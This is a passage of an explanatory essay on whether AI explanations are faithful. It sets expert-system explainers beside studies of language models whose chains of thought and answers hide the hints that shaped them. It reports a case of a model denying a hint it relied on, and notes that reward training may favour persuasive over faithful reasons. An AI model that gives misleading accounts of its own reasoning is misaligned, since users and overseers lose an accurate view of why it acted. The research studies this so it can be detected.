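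Claude isn't the only model that adds this way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized language models represented numbers as points on a kind of helix, and proposed that they add by manipulating these helices. This supports the part of Anthropic's finding about computation, but the paper didn't test how the models explain themselves.

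Sometimes the written steps match the model's computation. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64 for a problem, Anthropic's researchers saw the network represent the intermediate step, the square root of 64. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead there. Rex also built an argument for an answer it had already received, but its designers had a correct record of where that answer came from.

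Finding no evidence of a calculation does not show that there was none. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short inputs, and that some of what they show may come from the tools instead of the model. A person needs several hours to understand the result for an input of a few dozen words. An engineer could print MYCIN's trace at any time, but nobody can yet routinely produce a comparable trace for a language model's answers.

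### Faithfulness and plausibility

The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 would satisfy almost any reader, so satisfaction is a poor test of whether it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that language-processing researchers often confused faithfulness with *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Training a text generator on explanations written by people, as with Frogger, mainly promotes plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

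Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst kind in some settings. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction of whether someone will reoffend and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning.

They also warn against using people's performance as evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

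For the same reason, they say a test of an explanation's faithfulness should not involve human judgement of its quality. They write that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. Expert systems were an exception, because the knowledge engineer understood the program and the explanation was for someone else.

Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests relied on often unstated assumptions. One, which they describe without defending, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical answers. The assumption is wrong for expert systems, since two programs with entirely different rules can give the same diagnosis.

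Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants to avoid the problem altogether. A *black box* is a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that any separate explanation of such a model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that agreed with the model completely could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and she thinks users then can't trust the explanation or the model.

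A second argument doesn't depend on how often the surrogate and the model agree. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether people will be arrested again. Both factors are correlated with race in the data Rudin studied, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with a rule based on race. Its explanation might then be that the model predicts a man will be arrested again because he is black. In machine learning, a surrogate has high "fidelity" if it gives nearly the same outputs as the model, which is not what the word means in the expert-system literature. A surrogate can therefore have high fidelity and still be wrong about what produced the model's outputs. Rudin thinks this may have happened with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model that included race to COMPAS's scores and accused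 COMPAS of depending on race.

She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. She also separates understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works, which is close to Wick's distinction between decision explanations and world explanations.

Rudin recommends models that people can read directly. She reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. She expects such cases more generally because the data often allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and the larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one.

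Her first argument proves less than it seems to, because an explanation can be incomplete and still be true. "The program lowered the dose because potassium was low" can be true without describing the rest of the program. Her argument about race is harder to answer, because the explanation in that case names the wrong cause.

Ribeiro and colleagues defend post-hoc explanation by pointing out that simple models don't suit every task. A model that scores five or ten features may be fine for medical risk but is no use for text. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from data with a limited number of meaningful measurements. She concedes that some fields might need a black box, though she had not encountered such a field in her own high-stakes work.

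Jacovi and Goldberg add that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Researchers had thought they could read a network's reasons from its *attention*, a mechanism that gives parts of the input different weights, but later work cast doubt on this. They also think no method will meet a demand for perfect faithfulness, so they would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular task, or even a particular input, and decide whether that is enough. LIME could already do part of this, because it can estimate how well the surrogate matches the model around each answer and show the user the result. For the rule about race, however, a good match would only make the wrong cause look better supported.

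### Planting a cause

Researchers who can't observe the real reason for an answer can supply one and check whether the explanation includes it. Maier did this when he set the cord swinging. With language models, researchers usually add a hint to a question. They ask the question with and without the hint, pick out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the hint appears in the model's written reasons.

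According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues provided the founding demonstration of the problem in modern language models in 2023. When they added text that pointed to a particular answer, the models' answers shifted significantly towards it, but their *chains of thought*, the steps they wrote out before answering, did not mention the added text. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that *reasoning models* also failed to acknowledge hints when writing the long working text that precedes their answers. In some documented cases, a model wrote that it saw no hint in the question, although its answer clearly depended on one.

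The usual score is the share of these changed answers for which the model acknowledged the hint. If 200 answers change when a hint is added and the model mentions the hint in 140 of them, the score is 70 per cent. But a language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so some of the 200 could have changed without the hint, in which case the model had no influence to acknowledge.

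*Lie to Me* (2026) tested a range of reasoning models and found large differences between them. Hints that applied social pressure got fewer acknowledgements than hints that involved breaking a rule. It also compared the models' working text with the answers they went on to give. In three models, the difference was extreme:

| Model | Working text acknowledged the hint | Answer acknowledged the hint |
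|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A reader who saw only these models' answers would almost never learn about the hint. This resembles the pattern in Rex, where the record of the run contains the cause but the explanation omits it. But the working text isn't a trace in MYCIN's sense, because the model writes it too, and Chen and colleagues found that it can leave out causes.

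The scores also depend on how the texts are marked. *Lie to Me* used two automatic methods to decide whether a text acknowledged a hint. One used the language model Claude Sonnet and gave an overall faithfulness score of 69.7 per cent. The other combined pattern matching with a different model and gave 82.6 per cent. For hints that appealed to a tested model's tendency to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The methods may disagree about sentences like "the user thinks it's B, but let me check", which mention the hint without stating that it decided the answer. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies marked the texts in the same way.

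*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers inserted a sentence into a model's working text as if the model had written it, for example an instruction to avoid mentioning Einstein. The insertions reliably changed the answers, though the more plausible ones had less effect on DeepSeek-R1. When asked to explain their answers, most models mentioned a plausible inserted reason only some of the time and almost never mentioned an extreme one. Qwen3-235B mentioned plausible reasons more often, but extreme ones in only 17.9 per cent of cases. An explanation that mainly leaves out extreme reasons is especially likely to mislead, because those are the reasons a user would most want to know.

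*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the model. Suppose a hint leads a model to consider option B first, and the steps it then writes determine its answer. The text would leave out the hint, but everything in it would be true. The hint test can't distinguish this case from one in which the model settled on B and then added the steps. To tell them apart, researchers would also need to change the written steps and see whether the answer changes.

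### How much the earlier writers anticipated

The table sets the later worry beside what writers on expert systems had published by 1994.

| Part of the later worry | Treatment between 1988 and 1994 |
|---|---|
| An explanation may use steps the system never took | Wick and Thompson stated this as an advantage |
| People fill in forgotten reasoning when they explain themselves | Wick stated this and wanted programs to do likewise |
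| Readers may mistake the stated reasons for the real ones | Kühn and Birk raised this against their own tool |
| Users' trust requires faithful explanations | Moore and Paris made fidelity their first requirement |
| There may be no usable record of the reasoning | Chandrasekaran gave this as a reason to concoct a justification |
| A system may produce such explanations without anyone having designed it to | Not part of the debate, which concerned explainers that people built for the purpose |
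| Training may reward convincing explanations | Not part of the debate, since these explainers did not learn from readers' approval |
| Finding the real cause may require an experiment | Not a general problem, because engineers could usually read the rules |

The early writers therefore anticipated the central objection quite precisely. But Kühn and Birk could reply that developers still had the trace. That reply no longer works when developers can't read the trace either.

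Training is the largest omission. Developers train language models partly with *reward models*, which score outputs so that training can encourage the better ones. If the scores reflect what people find convincing, training will favour convincing reasons whether or not they are faithful. The people who rated Theta's explanations gave almost the same marks whether the answers were right or wrong, so rewarding such ratings would do little to discourage persuasive arguments for wrong answers. With Rex, someone had to write each new causal link and could at least see what he had changed.

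Wick treated the separate explainer as a check on what a system had learned. He did not consider that the explainer might also learn, and learn mainly to produce explanations that readers like.

### Whether the later authors knew the earlier work

The similarities don't show that the earlier work influenced the later work, and the citations provide little evidence that it did. The LIME paper, *Rationalization*, and the papers by Rudin and by Jacovi and Goldberg don't cite Wick and Thompson.

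These papers trace their ideas elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 1996 paper on extracting decision trees from neural networks among the earlier attempts to imitate a model with a readable one. Much like Wick, Ehsan and colleagues start from the observation that people may lack full conscious access to their reasons. They cite no one for it in 2017, and the oldest explanation program they mention dates from 2004. Rudin dates the field to at least the early 1990s and cites a 1993 paper on simple classification rules. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the term "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 book on the foundations of mathematics, although Swartout, Moore and Paris had asked for faithful explanations from expert systems.

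The 2020 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and the 2021 history by Confalonieri and colleagues both describe Wick and Thompson's work on reconstructive explanation. Judging by the four reference lists, the later researchers appear to have found the problem independently, but four lists are a small sample, and a researcher can learn an idea from a teacher or a textbook without citing it.
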